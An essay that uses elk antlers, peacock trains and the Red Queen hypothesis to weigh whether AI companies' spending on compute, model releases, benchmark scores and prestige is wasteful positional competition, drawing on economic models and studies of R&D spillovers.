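# Peacock Tails and Antlers as Models of Wasteful AI Races

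## Robert Frank's antlers, Fisher's peacock and the Red Queen

The antlers of the bull elk and the tail of the peacock are standard examples of traits that help an animal only by letting it outdo its rivals. A bull with large antlers beats a bull with smaller ones, but if all bulls grow larger antlers, no bull gains an advantage and every bull carries more weight. Economists use the same reasoning to explain how people, firms and countries can spend heavily on a contest and end up no better placed than before. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, compete over benchmark scores, computing power and prestige, and some of their spending may follow this pattern. Little published work explicitly compares them to elk or peacocks, but the economic argument is well developed. Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, gave it its best-known form in *The Darwin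 Economy* (2011).

Frank disputes the belief that competition always serves the common good. Adam Smith observed that when a firm improves a product to win customers, rivals soon copy it, so the lasting benefit goes to consumers. Frank accepts this but treats it as a special case of something Charles Darwin understood better: a trait spreads because it helps the individual that bears it, whatever it does to the group. In an essay adapted from the book, Frank illustrates this with elk. Bulls mate with several females if they can, which leaves other bulls with none, so they fight bitterly and selection favours bigger antlers. These often span more than four feet and weigh more than forty pounds, a serious handicap when wolves chase a bull into dense woods. If every bull's antlers were half the size, each fight would end as before, but every bull would escape more easily.

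In the 2015 conversation *Sorry Adam Smith, the Father of Economics is Charles Darwin*, Wilson and Frank discuss why elk have four-foot antlers and not forty-foot ones. Natural selection sets a limit, but nothing makes that limit the best size for the bulls. One animal can't fix the problem alone. Farnam Street's *The Darwin Economy* gives the example of elephant seals, among which a male much lighter than the others would never win a mate. In an antler race, then, rivals put more and more resources into a trait that decides contests between them and matters only relative to the others'.

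Two terms help apply the idea to people. Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, defines a positional good as one whose value depends strongly on how it compares with others of its kind. A positional externality is the loss that one competitor's gain in rank imposes on the rest. Frank's favourite example is the job interview. A £1,200 suit helps a candidate for a post at an investment bank a little if the others wear £500 suits, but if they all buy £1,200 suits, each has the same chance as before and less money. Candidates buy the more expensive suit because a cheap one may lose them the job, not out of envy.

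On this account, waste also requires that rank matter more for some goods than for others. Frank (2005) says in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* that most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house among 2,000-square-foot houses over a 4,000-square-foot house among 6,000-square-foot ones. But most would also choose four weeks of holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one. So people work longer to buy better houses than their neighbours, the neighbours do the same, and they all lose leisure. If rank mattered equally for both goods, the incentives to seek more of each would cancel out and there would be no race. Collins (2011), in *Robert Frank's The Darwin Economy*, describes a recurring example from Frank's book in which workers give up safety for higher wages to afford homes in the best school districts, but bid up house prices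 there without getting ahead of one another.

### A contest with numbers

A simple contest, which is not taken from Frank, shows how much a race of this kind can consume. Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V. Rival i spends x_i, gets none of it back, and wins with a probability equal to its share of total spending. Its expected profit is:

V · x_i / (x_1 + … + x_n) − x_i

If the other rivals together spend Y, one more unit of spending raises rival i's expected winnings by V·Y/(x_i + Y)². The rival goes on spending until that gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. Identical rivals all stop at the same amount x, so Y is (n − 1)x and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Rearranged:

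x = V(n − 1)/n²

With a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 in total, and five spend 16 each, or 80 in total. For n rivals and a prize of V, total spending is V(n − 1)/n, which approaches the whole prize as more rivals enter. Each rival's expected gain after spending is V/n², which is 25 with two rivals and 4 with five.

If all rivals cut their spending by the same share, their odds of winning don't change, even if they spent unequal amounts. Halving every x_i, for example, halves both the top and the bottom of the fraction that gives the odds. If two rivals each cut from 25 to 12.5, each still wins half the time, and each one's expected profit rises from 25 to 37.5. If only one of them cuts, it wins one time in three and its expected profit falls to about 20.8. An agreement to cut is fragile because the most profitable response to an opponent who spends 12.5 is to raise spending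 to about 22.9, which wins about 65 percent of the time and brings an expected profit of about 41.8.

The result assumes, first, that the odds depend on ratios. If the gap in pounds between two racks decides a fight, halving both narrows the gap and gives the weaker bull a better chance. The second assumption is that spending only affects the odds. If each unit spent also creates something worth 0.6 to somebody outside the contest, halving the two rivals' total of 50 saves 25 but destroys 15, so the net saving is only 10. If the by-product were worth more than 1 per unit, the cut would do harm. An equal cut is therefore a useful test, because any benefit that disappears when everyone cuts back together was not positional.

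Frank's critics have used the test against him. Frank calls school quality "an inherently relative concept", and a reviewer for the Cato Institute replies that, if so, halving all school funding should leave no pupil worse off. This is a good reply, because children at a well-funded school learn things worth knowing whatever other children learn. "Inherently" is therefore too strong, and Frank's own definition, on which goods are positional by degrees, is safer. The reviewer also proposes letting only the wealthy vote on the progressive consumption tax that Frank favours. If they really lose nothing when all of them spend less, well over 90 percent should vote yes, which the reviewer doubts. *Cardinal Sins*, which models status competition formally, also gives reason for doubt. It confirms that the pursuit of relative position is inefficient but finds that the allocation with the highest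 total welfare can leave the rich worse off than the race did, so ending a wasteful race does not necessarily benefit every competitor.

The Mises Institute makes a different complaint, that rivalry need not escalate without end because people may stop when the cost gets too high. This is true in the contest, but it changes little, because both rivals choose to stop at 25, and by then they have together spent half the value of the prize.

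*Robert Frank on Context Externalities and Positional Goods* (Conversable Economist, 2012) raises the broader concern that calling all social pressure a market failure in need of correction stretches the term too far, since such pressure shapes churchgoing, schooling, drug use and the age at which people have children. This concern has some force for weddings and mansions, where the harm comes largely from changes in what people regard as adequate. It has much less force for interviews, where a candidate loses something tangible when a rival spends more. *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax* (McClure and Lee, 2024) adds that capitalism often turns luxuries into necessities over time, so looking at who outspends whom at one moment can miss a later benefit to everyone.

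### Rivals, audiences and the Red Queen

Writers often use antlers, peacock tails and the Red Queen interchangeably, but the three involve different mechanisms and might waste resources in different ways.

Bulls fight with their antlers, and a bull wins by pushing harder than his rival. Competition even affects how large a male's antlers grow within his lifetime. *Social environment modulates investment in sex trait versus lifespan* reports that red deer, in wild populations and in captivity over two consecutive years, grew bigger antlers when they faced more rivalry. The contest formula predicts something similar, at least when a male goes from having no rival to having one.

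A peacock courts a peahen by raising and rattling his train in front of her, and she chooses whether to mate with him. *Biomechanics of the Peacock's Display* reports that males whose eyespots are more iridescent obtain more matings. The peahens' preference can itself evolve, and R. A. Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, explained the consequences in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). If some peahens prefer longer trains, perhaps because train length once went with good health, they mate with long-trained males. Their offspring inherit genes for the long train from the father and genes for the preference from the mother, although only sons show the train and only daughters act on the preference. Over generations, the two sets of genes become correlated across the population. When choosy females give long-trained males more offspring, the preference therefore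 spreads along with the train, and a stronger preference then favours still longer trains. Biologists call this runaway selection. According to *A long tail of truth and beauty*, the ornament grows until the harm to survival outweighs the benefit in mates.

So in a runaway, the audience's taste is part of the problem. Bulls would face the same kind of fight the next autumn if they all halved their antlers. But if peacocks all halved their trains, peahens would still prefer long ones, and the old length would return unless that taste changed too.

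A rival account holds that extravagant displays are useful as costly signals, which are informative because weaker competitors find them harder to produce. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that the peacock's train is such a signal, a handicap that only a strong male can carry. The Wilson Quarterly's *Showing Off*, a review of Zahavi's later book with Avishag Zahavi, summarizes their thesis as the claim that much apparent excess in nature is really a form of economy. If they are right, the peahen can judge a male's strength from his train, which she could not do if any male could match it. Biologists have not settled which account fits, and *A long tail of truth and beauty* doubts that either one explains the peacock.

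The Red Queen hypothesis concerns change over time. Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist, argued in a 1973 paper, *A New Evolutionary Law*, that groups of species seem to face a roughly constant risk of extinction however long they have already lasted. His explanation was that each species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which keep evolving, so a species that improves only keeps up. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in one place. Species can still make very large real improvements under these conditions. A modern gazelle would easily outrun an ancient cheetah, but it remains in danger because modern cheetahs are fast too.

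This bears on Frank's argument, because he uses running speed as his example of healthy competition. He argues that a faster gazelle escapes more often and that fast gazelles are good for the species, whereas big antlers only make bulls miserable. The science writer John Whitfield rejected the contrast in a review for Slate, writing that "all evolution is positional." When one gazelle got faster, the slower ones got eaten, and then the cheetahs got faster too. Speed uses energy that could have gone into offspring, and legs built for it break more easily, so both species would have done better to stay slow. Whitfield thinks Frank could have swapped the examples, since few predators will risk being gored by a bull elk. National Review made the opposite objection, that the gazelle's case is the common one in nature and the elk's is the exception.

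Whitfield is right that traits, including speed, spread by giving an animal an advantage over its competitors. But Frank's argument is about what a trait does once every animal has it, and his other example, the eyesight of hawks, illustrates this better than the gazelle. Sharp eyesight spread because sharp-eyed hawks out-reproduced their neighbours. Now that nearly all hawks have it, it gives them no advantage over one another, but it still helps them find prey. If every hawk's eyesight were halved, all hawks would go hungrier, whereas halving every bull's antlers would not change which bulls win.

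The example of the cheetah shows the reply's limit. If only gazelles ran half as fast, they would suffer, but if cheetahs slowed by half too, both species may gain, provided Whitfield is right about the burdens of speed. Whether running speed counts as wasteful thus depends on which animals slow down, so anyone who applies the test has to say which competitors it includes.

### What antlers and trains cost

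Frank's image also implies that these traits are a heavy burden outside the contest, and for the peacock the evidence of that is surprisingly weak. In a 2014 study, Graham Askew, a biologist at Leeds, filmed five Indian peacocks taking off, first with their full trains and then with the trains clipped at the end of the breeding season. The feathers weigh about 300 grams and can be more than a metre and a half long. The University of Leeds' *Peacock's train is not such a drag* reports that Askew calculated the power each bird put into accelerating and climbing over the first two wing beats and found no significant difference. In a wind tunnel the train doubled the drag, but drag accounts for very little of the effort of take-off. Five birds are too few to rule out a small effect, and Askew noted that the train might still hamper running or stability in flight. Growing the train takes about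 3 percent of a male's daily energy.

The train does not seem to make walking harder either. Thavarajah, Tickle and colleagues (2016), in *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance*, put peacocks on a treadmill inside a sealed box and measured the oxygen they used. They tested ten birds in May, when trains were complete, and nine in November, when trains had barely begun to regrow. Birds with full trains used less energy. At 0.75 metres per second, the fitted curves give about 4.2 watts per kilogram above resting with the train and 5.1 without it. This does not show that the train helps a peacock to walk, since the seasons differ in other ways and breeding males may have more muscle. Extra muscle would support Frank's argument, because if a peacock's body has adapted to carry the train, some of the burden lies in that adaptation and clipping the feathers will not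 reveal it. *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers*, however, reviewed the literature and found no evidence that males with full trains run a higher risk from predators, and in one feral population the adult males that predators took tended to have relatively small trains.

Moose need up to 20 percent more energy while growing their antlers, according to *Weapons Evolve Faster Than Sperm in Bovids and Cervids*. But Frank's claim is about wolves, and the best field study of elk and wolves suggests the opposite. In *Predation shapes the evolutionary traits of cervid weapons*, Metz, Emlen and colleagues (2018) made use of the staggered timing of antler shedding in Yellowstone National Park, where bull elk drop their antlers at different times over two to three months from March. For some weeks, wolves encounter bulls with and without antlers in the same herds.

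The researchers watched 55 encounters in which they could see whether every male still had antlers. The odds of an attack were 3.6 times higher when at least one bull had shed (85 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 11.7). Among the 37 encounters with groups of two or more, the odds were 9.7 times higher, but the interval was very wide (2.2 to 60.3). A single wolf pack accounted for 41 of the 55 observations. More convincing evidence comes from a larger sample, in which Metz and colleagues compared 216 bulls that wolves had killed in March between 2004 and 2016 with 460 living bulls classified in surveys from 2005 to 2008. In both halves of March, bulls without antlers made up a larger share of the dead than of the living.

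Weakness does not explain this, because among the bulls that wolves killed, those that had shed their antlers tended to be in better condition, with more fat in their bone marrow. The researchers suggest that strong males shed early because they gain most from an early start on next year's antlers. In red deer, early shedders grow heavier antlers. Elk often stand their ground against wolves, and they keep their antlers about three months longer after the mating season than moose, whose size protects them.

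So Frank's elk example is partly wrong. Antlers encumber a bull that meets a wolf, but they also deter the wolf, and that protection would benefit him even if he had no rivals. By-products like this reduce the benefit of shrinking every bull's antlers equally. Other weapons fit Frank's argument better. *Natural selection increases female fitness* describes an experiment in which predatory bugs killed 45 of 70 male beetles within half an hour and were more likely to attack males with larger mandibles. Over generations of predation on males, the mandibles shrank and females became fitter, so in that species the males' weapons had burdened the females too.

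The Yellowstone results still do not show that halving every rack would hurt the bulls. Metz and colleagues compared bulls with antlers to bulls without them, and half-sized antlers might deter a wolf almost as well as full-sized ones. They did not test whether a large rack traps a bull in thick timber. They also measured which bulls wolves prefer, which may depend partly on how a bull's antlers compare with those of other bulls. A wolf that can choose will take the unarmed bull, but if all bulls had smaller antlers, none would be an easier target because its neighbours were better armed. Trimming the antlers of only some bulls in a herd would therefore not settle the question. Researchers would need to reduce antler size across whole herds and count how many bulls survived the winter.

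## The case that AI companies compete wastefully for rank

AI companies compete for computing power, the newest model, benchmark scores and scientific credit. The case that they waste much of this effort is stronger if made separately for each of the four, because each resembles a different mechanism. Computing power is most like antlers, since a company with more of it can train and run better models than its rivals and take their customers. New releases resemble Red Queen dynamics, because each one makes the models already on sale less valuable. Benchmark scores are more like the peacock's train, because companies show them to customers, investors and journalists, who then choose among the companies. Credit for a discovery is positional almost by definition, since only one company can be first.

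*The Darwinian Trap* (2024), by the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn, describes the AI race in evolutionary terms. Rönn argues that selection acts on companies and countries as well as organisms, and often rewards behaviour that harms everyone in the long run. His examples, which he summarizes in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, include cancer, overfishing, grade inflation and the contest between the United States and China to build superintelligence. But he writes about harmful selection pressure in general rather than spending on rank. Overfishing destroys a stock that all the boats depend on, while bigger antlers mostly burden the bull that grows them. Rönn's main fear about AI is that it will make new weapons possible, so his book does more to support the view that the race is dangerous than that it is wasteful.

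### Computing power as antlers

The economist Wolfgang Kuhle offers a more exact argument. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, models people who invest in education to earn higher wages, and then suggests reading the same model as one of firms that invest in the intelligence of their chatbots. On that reading, a firm's income is proportional to:

e^[αc·y + (1 − α)c·(y − m)]

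Here y is the skill of the firm's model, m is the average skill of all firms' models, and c measures how steeply income rises with skill. A share α of the return comes from the model's own skill, and the remaining 1 − α comes from beating rivals, for instance in a market where most users choose whichever product is slightly ahead.

A firm deciding how much to invest takes the average m as given. One more unit of skill raises both terms in the brackets, so the firm expects its income to grow at the rate c. But if every firm gains that unit, m rises too, the second term doesn't change, and income grows only at the rate αc. So part of each firm's expected return comes at the others' expense. Kuhle proves that when α is strictly between 0 and 1, firms invest more than would maximize their joint income after costs.

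A calculation from Kuhle's equations, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how large the excess can be. Suppose skill is the natural logarithm of investment I, so that each doubling of investment adds the same amount of skill. If K stands for the constants, firms acting separately stop investing when K·c·I^(αc − 1) = 1. Firms acting together would stop when K·α·c·I^(αc − 1) = 1. Solving each for I and dividing gives:

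private investment / optimal investment = α^(−1/(1 − αc))

When α and c are both 0.5, the ratio is about 2.5. If each firm on its own would choose to spend 100, the model gives these results for a single firm:

| Case | Spending | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm spends what suits it best | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| This firm alone halves its spending | 50 | 141 | 91 |
| Every firm halves its spending | 50 | 168 | 118 |
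| Every firm spends the joint optimum | 40 | 159 | 119 |

As in the simple contest for a prize, a firm loses if it cuts spending alone, but firms gain if they cut together. But the waste is much smaller than the 2.5 ratio of actual to optimal spending suggests. Of every 100 a firm spends, 60 is above the optimum and 41 of that comes back as extra income, so 19 is wasted. Unlike in a pure antler race, skill gained through investment is worth something here even when every firm has it.

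The answer also depends heavily on α, which Kuhle does not estimate for AI firms. With c still at 0.5, firms spend about a fifth more than the optimum if α is 0.9, and eleven times the optimum if α is 0.1. The optimum includes only the firms' income and leaves out any benefit to users beyond the price they pay.

Kuhle also considers a version without rivalry in which the payoff to skill rises so steeply that firms invest as much as they can borrow. Kuhle cites the roughly $700 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle planned to spend on AI in 2026 as a sign that this is happening. Google planned to spend $185 billion, more than its cash flow of $165 billion the year before.

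Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the total capital spending Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In the third quarter the four spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after such spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over the same year. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

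These totals overstate spending on AI because they include other capital projects. Amazon, for example, says only that most of its spending goes to its cloud division. Heavy spending also doesn't prove that companies are racing for rank, since a company with customers waiting would have reason to build even if it had no rivals. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply.

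The case depends on why the companies spend. Chris Brightman, of the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) that they spend largely to protect their existing businesses. He described each company's motive in an interview for Tully (2026), *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*. Amazon would lose cloud customers if it had no AI services to offer. Microsoft has to defend its office software against Google, Alphabet has to defend Google's search engine against Microsoft, and Meta has to keep the other three out of its advertising business. Brightman thinks this is rational for each company but can destroy returns for the industry. In the late 1990s, telecom operators all laid fibre-optic cable to avoid falling behind one another, prices collapsed, and investors took the losses.

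Brightman infers these motives from the companies' positions, but their executives' statements are consistent with them. According to NBC DFW, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that there was a meaningful chance many companies were overbuilding, and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai conceded that his company might be spending too much but saw little choice. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg told an interviewer a year later that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk.

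These remarks are less conclusive than they look. A company may fear building too slowly because a rival will take its customers, or because it will miss the chance to make something valuable. Only the first fear would disappear if all companies slowed down together. Zuckerberg was discussing the possible arrival of superintelligence, which could prompt either fear. The fibre example is also ambiguous, since the fall in prices that hurt investors helped everyone who used the cables.

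### New releases and the Red Queen

A company that stops improving its models does not keep its position, because its rivals go on releasing better ones. The closest formal treatment concerns financial traders, not AI companies. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, studies traders who use computing power to find patterns in market data. Each of N traders chooses how fast to expand its computing budget, a rate written γ_i, and receives:

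R(γ_i − γ̄) − C(γ_i) − δ(γ̄)·S

The first term is the benefit of expanding faster than the average rate γ̄. The second is the cost. The third is the loss on S, the trader's stock of patterns that others have not yet found, which loses value faster as traders in general expand. When all traders are alike, they settle on the rate γ* at which:

R′(0)·(1 − 1/N) − δ′(γ*)·S/N = C′(γ*)

The left side is what a trader gains from expanding slightly faster, and the right side is what that costs. A trader's own expansion also raises the average, which takes away 1/N of the gain in relative position. It makes everyone's patterns go stale sooner too, but the trader counts only its own loss, which is 1/N of the total. With more traders, each keeps more of the gain and counts less of the loss, so each has more reason to expand. They all end up with no lead, having paid for the computing and made their existing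 patterns less valuable. Noguer i Alonso concludes that a planner would cut purely relative effort to zero, unless the effort also uncovered something new of value to society.

Applied to AI, S would be the future earnings of models already on sale. Faster releases would give a company less time to recover what it spent on training, so the comparison with trading holds in that respect. But a pattern in share prices becomes nearly worthless once every trader knows it, whereas a model that writes good software still does so after a better one appears. The older model's owner loses revenue but its users lose nothing, so only part of the trader's loss applies to AI.

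AI models are clearly improving fast. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest set. When the tier was new, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. A lead on this benchmark could therefore have kept its value for fourteen months at most. However, the rise doesn't show that rivalry set the pace, and it is an absolute improvement as well as a change of rank, like the speed of the modern gazelle.

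Hardware ages quickly too. Brightman reports that the hourly rent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, fell from nearly $8 in 2024 to under $3 in late 2025, and to under $1 on the open market in early 2026. Brightman estimates that such chips earn most of their return in about three years. If so, only about $215 billion of the $650 billion in spending then forecast for 2026 would add to the companies' capital, and the rest would replace obsolete equipment. Tully notes that Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, disagrees and puts the useful life at five to six years. Even on Brightman's figures, old chips lose value because new ones do more computing for the same electricity, so a company that replaces them ends up with more computing power. It may still gain no ground on rivals that do the same.

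### Benchmark scores as displays

For several years the best-known display was a place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Arena estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

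In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the Arena before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, it eventually made one public, in second place. Singh and colleagues suspect that this practice explains some very quick changes at the top of the leaderboard. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later.

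Private testing can raise a score even if it doesn't improve the model. Every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some variants score too high by luck, and a company that publishes the highest of many scores tends to publish a lucky one. To check this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper gives inconsistent results for its simulation of testing many variants, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, so it is less clear how much a company could gain this way.

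LMArena, which operates the Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulation relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated the true gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain disappears as new votes arrive. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6 percent of contests. LMArena added that any provider could test privately, that it had helped the AI company Cohere test nine models, and that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

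LMArena is probably right that the simulation exaggerated the effect. Its reply about overlapping margins is weaker, because a company that picks its best result is exploiting chance variation. The programmer Simon Willison had similarly complained that LMArena's first response, on Twitter, skipped the question of cherry-picking. Many of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

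If every company tested one variant instead of 27, none would get a bonus from luck, and the ranking would be at least as accurate. The effort that goes into gaining that bonus is therefore positional and wasteful. But companies also learn from private testing which of their variants people prefer, as LMArena says in its defence, and they would lose that knowledge.

Companies can also train models specifically to do well on a leaderboard. Singh and colleagues varied how much of a model's training data came from the Arena, then measured the model on ArenaHard, a separate test built to resemble the leaderboard. Raising the Arena's share from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an AI model, not a person, judges the answers. The experiment shows that a model can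 improve greatly on one test without improving much in general, but it doesn't establish how far such training would move a company up the real leaderboard.

Most displays are less standardized than the Arena. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2 percent were mentioned by only one developer and 38.5 percent for only one model. Developers reported results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created themselves. Developers also described the same test in different ways. Only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as a test of programming. Baack and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks serve more as "narrative devices"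 for telling a story of progress than as measuring instruments.

This finding supports the comparison with peacocks but weakens the one with antlers. Bulls have to fight each other with the same weapon, whereas a company that picks its own benchmark avoids a direct contest. Such a score also works poorly as a costly signal, since a weaker competitor can usually find some test on which it looks good. The audience does not seem to punish companies for choosing their own benchmarks. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology questions it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 percent of the year's mentions of that benchmark came after the report.

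Competition among AI developers partly resembles runaway selection. An audience chooses partly by a display, developers work to improve the display, and the display can become a worse indicator of quality. But in Fisher's process, the trait's success also strengthens the preference for it. To show the same for AI, researchers would have to find that the success of high-scoring models makes customers care more about scores. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Baack and colleagues measured what customers want or how it changes.

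One plausible way such feedback could arise is that the companies being judged increasingly help write the standards. Industry researchers made up 43.9 percent of benchmark authors across all the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues studied, and 49.3 percent for those published in 2025. But as the year went on, developers featured mathematics and coding less and tests of AI agents more. That looks like a shift in fashion between ornaments rather than a growing taste for the same one.

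### Prestige

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic competed over famous mathematics problems. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

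On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, that infinite speeds can arise without an outside force. Terence Tao (November 2026) discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Alpöge also used Anthropic's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released it the same day, according to Understanding AI (November 2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

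The theorems in this contest have value regardless of rank, but the credit for them is a positional good. If two companies race to prove the same statement, the second proof adds much less than the first, and most of the effort behind it is wasted. The Navier–Stokes case is only partly like this, because the later proof removed a condition that the earlier one needed. The dispute also suggests a less visible harm. Mathematicians who fear that a company will beat them to a result have reason to keep unfinished work to themselves, which slows everyone who could have built on it. One dispute isn't enough evidence to tell how common this is.

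Governments also seek prestige from technology, a subject the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart takes up in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (2022). The obvious precedent is the race to the Moon. In April 1961 President Kennedy asked his vice-president whether any space programme promised dramatic results and could be won by the United States. A state that wants an AI system mainly to have it first is in the same position as a company seeking credit for a proof, and it would lose no prestige if it and its rivals cut back equally. But governments also want AI for their armies and economies, and outsiders find it hard to tell these motives from the desire for prestige, because a government that wanted only prestige would still have reason to talk about security.

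## The case that competition in AI produces real gains

If all bull elk grew smaller antlers, the same bulls would win. If all AI companies went back to the models they sold two years ago, their ranking might stay about the same, but everyone who uses a model to write software or translate a document would be worse off. An equal cut in spending by every company would therefore destroy value that doesn't depend on rank. The argument that the race is wasteful holds only if the part of the return that comes from rank is large enough to outweigh the rest.

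The optimum in Kuhle's model leaves out two kinds of gain. A user who would pay $100 for a service and gets it for $20 gains $80 that no firm earns. And when one lab finds a better training method, rivals and outsiders can often reuse it without paying.

Adding these gains can reverse the conclusion that firms overinvest. Suppose every $1 that firms earn comes with a further benefit of s dollars to users and outsiders, and let α again be the share of the return that comes from a model's own quality. For each dollar of return that a firm expects from extra investment, society gains α(1 + s) dollars. Firms acting separately therefore spend the right amount when:

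α(1 + s) = 1

If α is 0.5, an outside benefit of $1 per dollar earned cancels the overinvestment, and a larger benefit means firms spend too little. If α is 0.1, the outside benefit must reach $9 per dollar earned to cancel the overinvestment.

Economists have some reason to expect AI to bring large benefits to people outside the companies building it. They call a technology with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity, a general purpose technology, and much of its value comes from what other people do with it. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, puts AI in this group. It accepts that the leading companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, but says it is misleading to describe whole countries this way. It also warns that electricity took decades to raise measured productivity, and that AI has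 not yet been shown to be a source of growth.

### What one firm's research does to others

The best evidence on how much of the return is positional comes from ordinary corporate research. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates two effects of a firm's research on other companies. Some learn from it and become more productive, while competitors lose business.

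To tell these effects apart, the economists measured how close firms were in technology and in the market. Firms are close in technology if their patents fall into the same classes, and close in the market if their sales come from the same industries. For each firm, the economists calculated two totals of all other firms' accumulated research, one weighted by closeness in technology and the other by closeness in the market. They then estimated how each total affected the firm's market value, patents, productivity and research spending. Since a boom in one field can raise every firm's research and value together, they also used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate the effect of other firms' research.

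Bloom and colleagues found that the spread of knowledge outweighed the loss of business, so that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the work with data up to 2015 and 1,985 American firms instead of 705. They put the social return at 57.7 percent and the private return at 13.6 percent, against 55.0 and 20.7 percent in the original study. Their formula also allows a breakdown of the newer figures, here as the yearly return on an extra $100 of research:

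| Source of the return | To the firm | To society |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own productivity | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| Business taken from rivals | $10.10 | none |
| Output of firms that learn from the research | none | $54.20 |
| Total | $13.60 | $57.70 |

About three-quarters of a firm's own return on research comes from gaining ground on its rivals, yet firms still do too little research because it benefits others so much. This is a serious problem for the view that AI races are wasteful, because evidence that companies spend mainly to beat each other doesn't show that they spend too much.

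The breakdown assumes that half of the value rivals lose comes from lost output and half from lower prices. If all of it came from lost output, the private return would be about 24 percent, still less than half the social return. The data also show signs of racing. When research by a firm's market rivals rose by 10 percent, the firm's own research rose by about 5.4 percent relative to sales, a response that grew stronger after 1995.

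The result may not apply to AI, however, because it describes research, whereas AI companies spend heavily on chips and data centres. A chip used to answer customers' questions teaches rivals very little. The result also depends on knowledge spreading between companies. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, notes that Chinese labs usually publish detailed papers with their models, while the leading American models are closed. Finally, the result measures the return on slightly increasing research from the levels common in the sample, where the median firm had 1,700 employees. The difference in size between those firms and AI companies may favour AI, since Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research brings lower social returns.

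Estimates made during a boom may also make the industry look better than it is. In the market-value data, the estimated benefit from other firms' knowledge was 48 percent larger in the ten years around the dot-com boom, and the estimated harm from rivals was 38 percent smaller. Lucking and colleagues attribute this to investors' enthusiasm for firms that did a lot of research. A study of AI companies today could have the same problem.

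### Prices, use and lasting results

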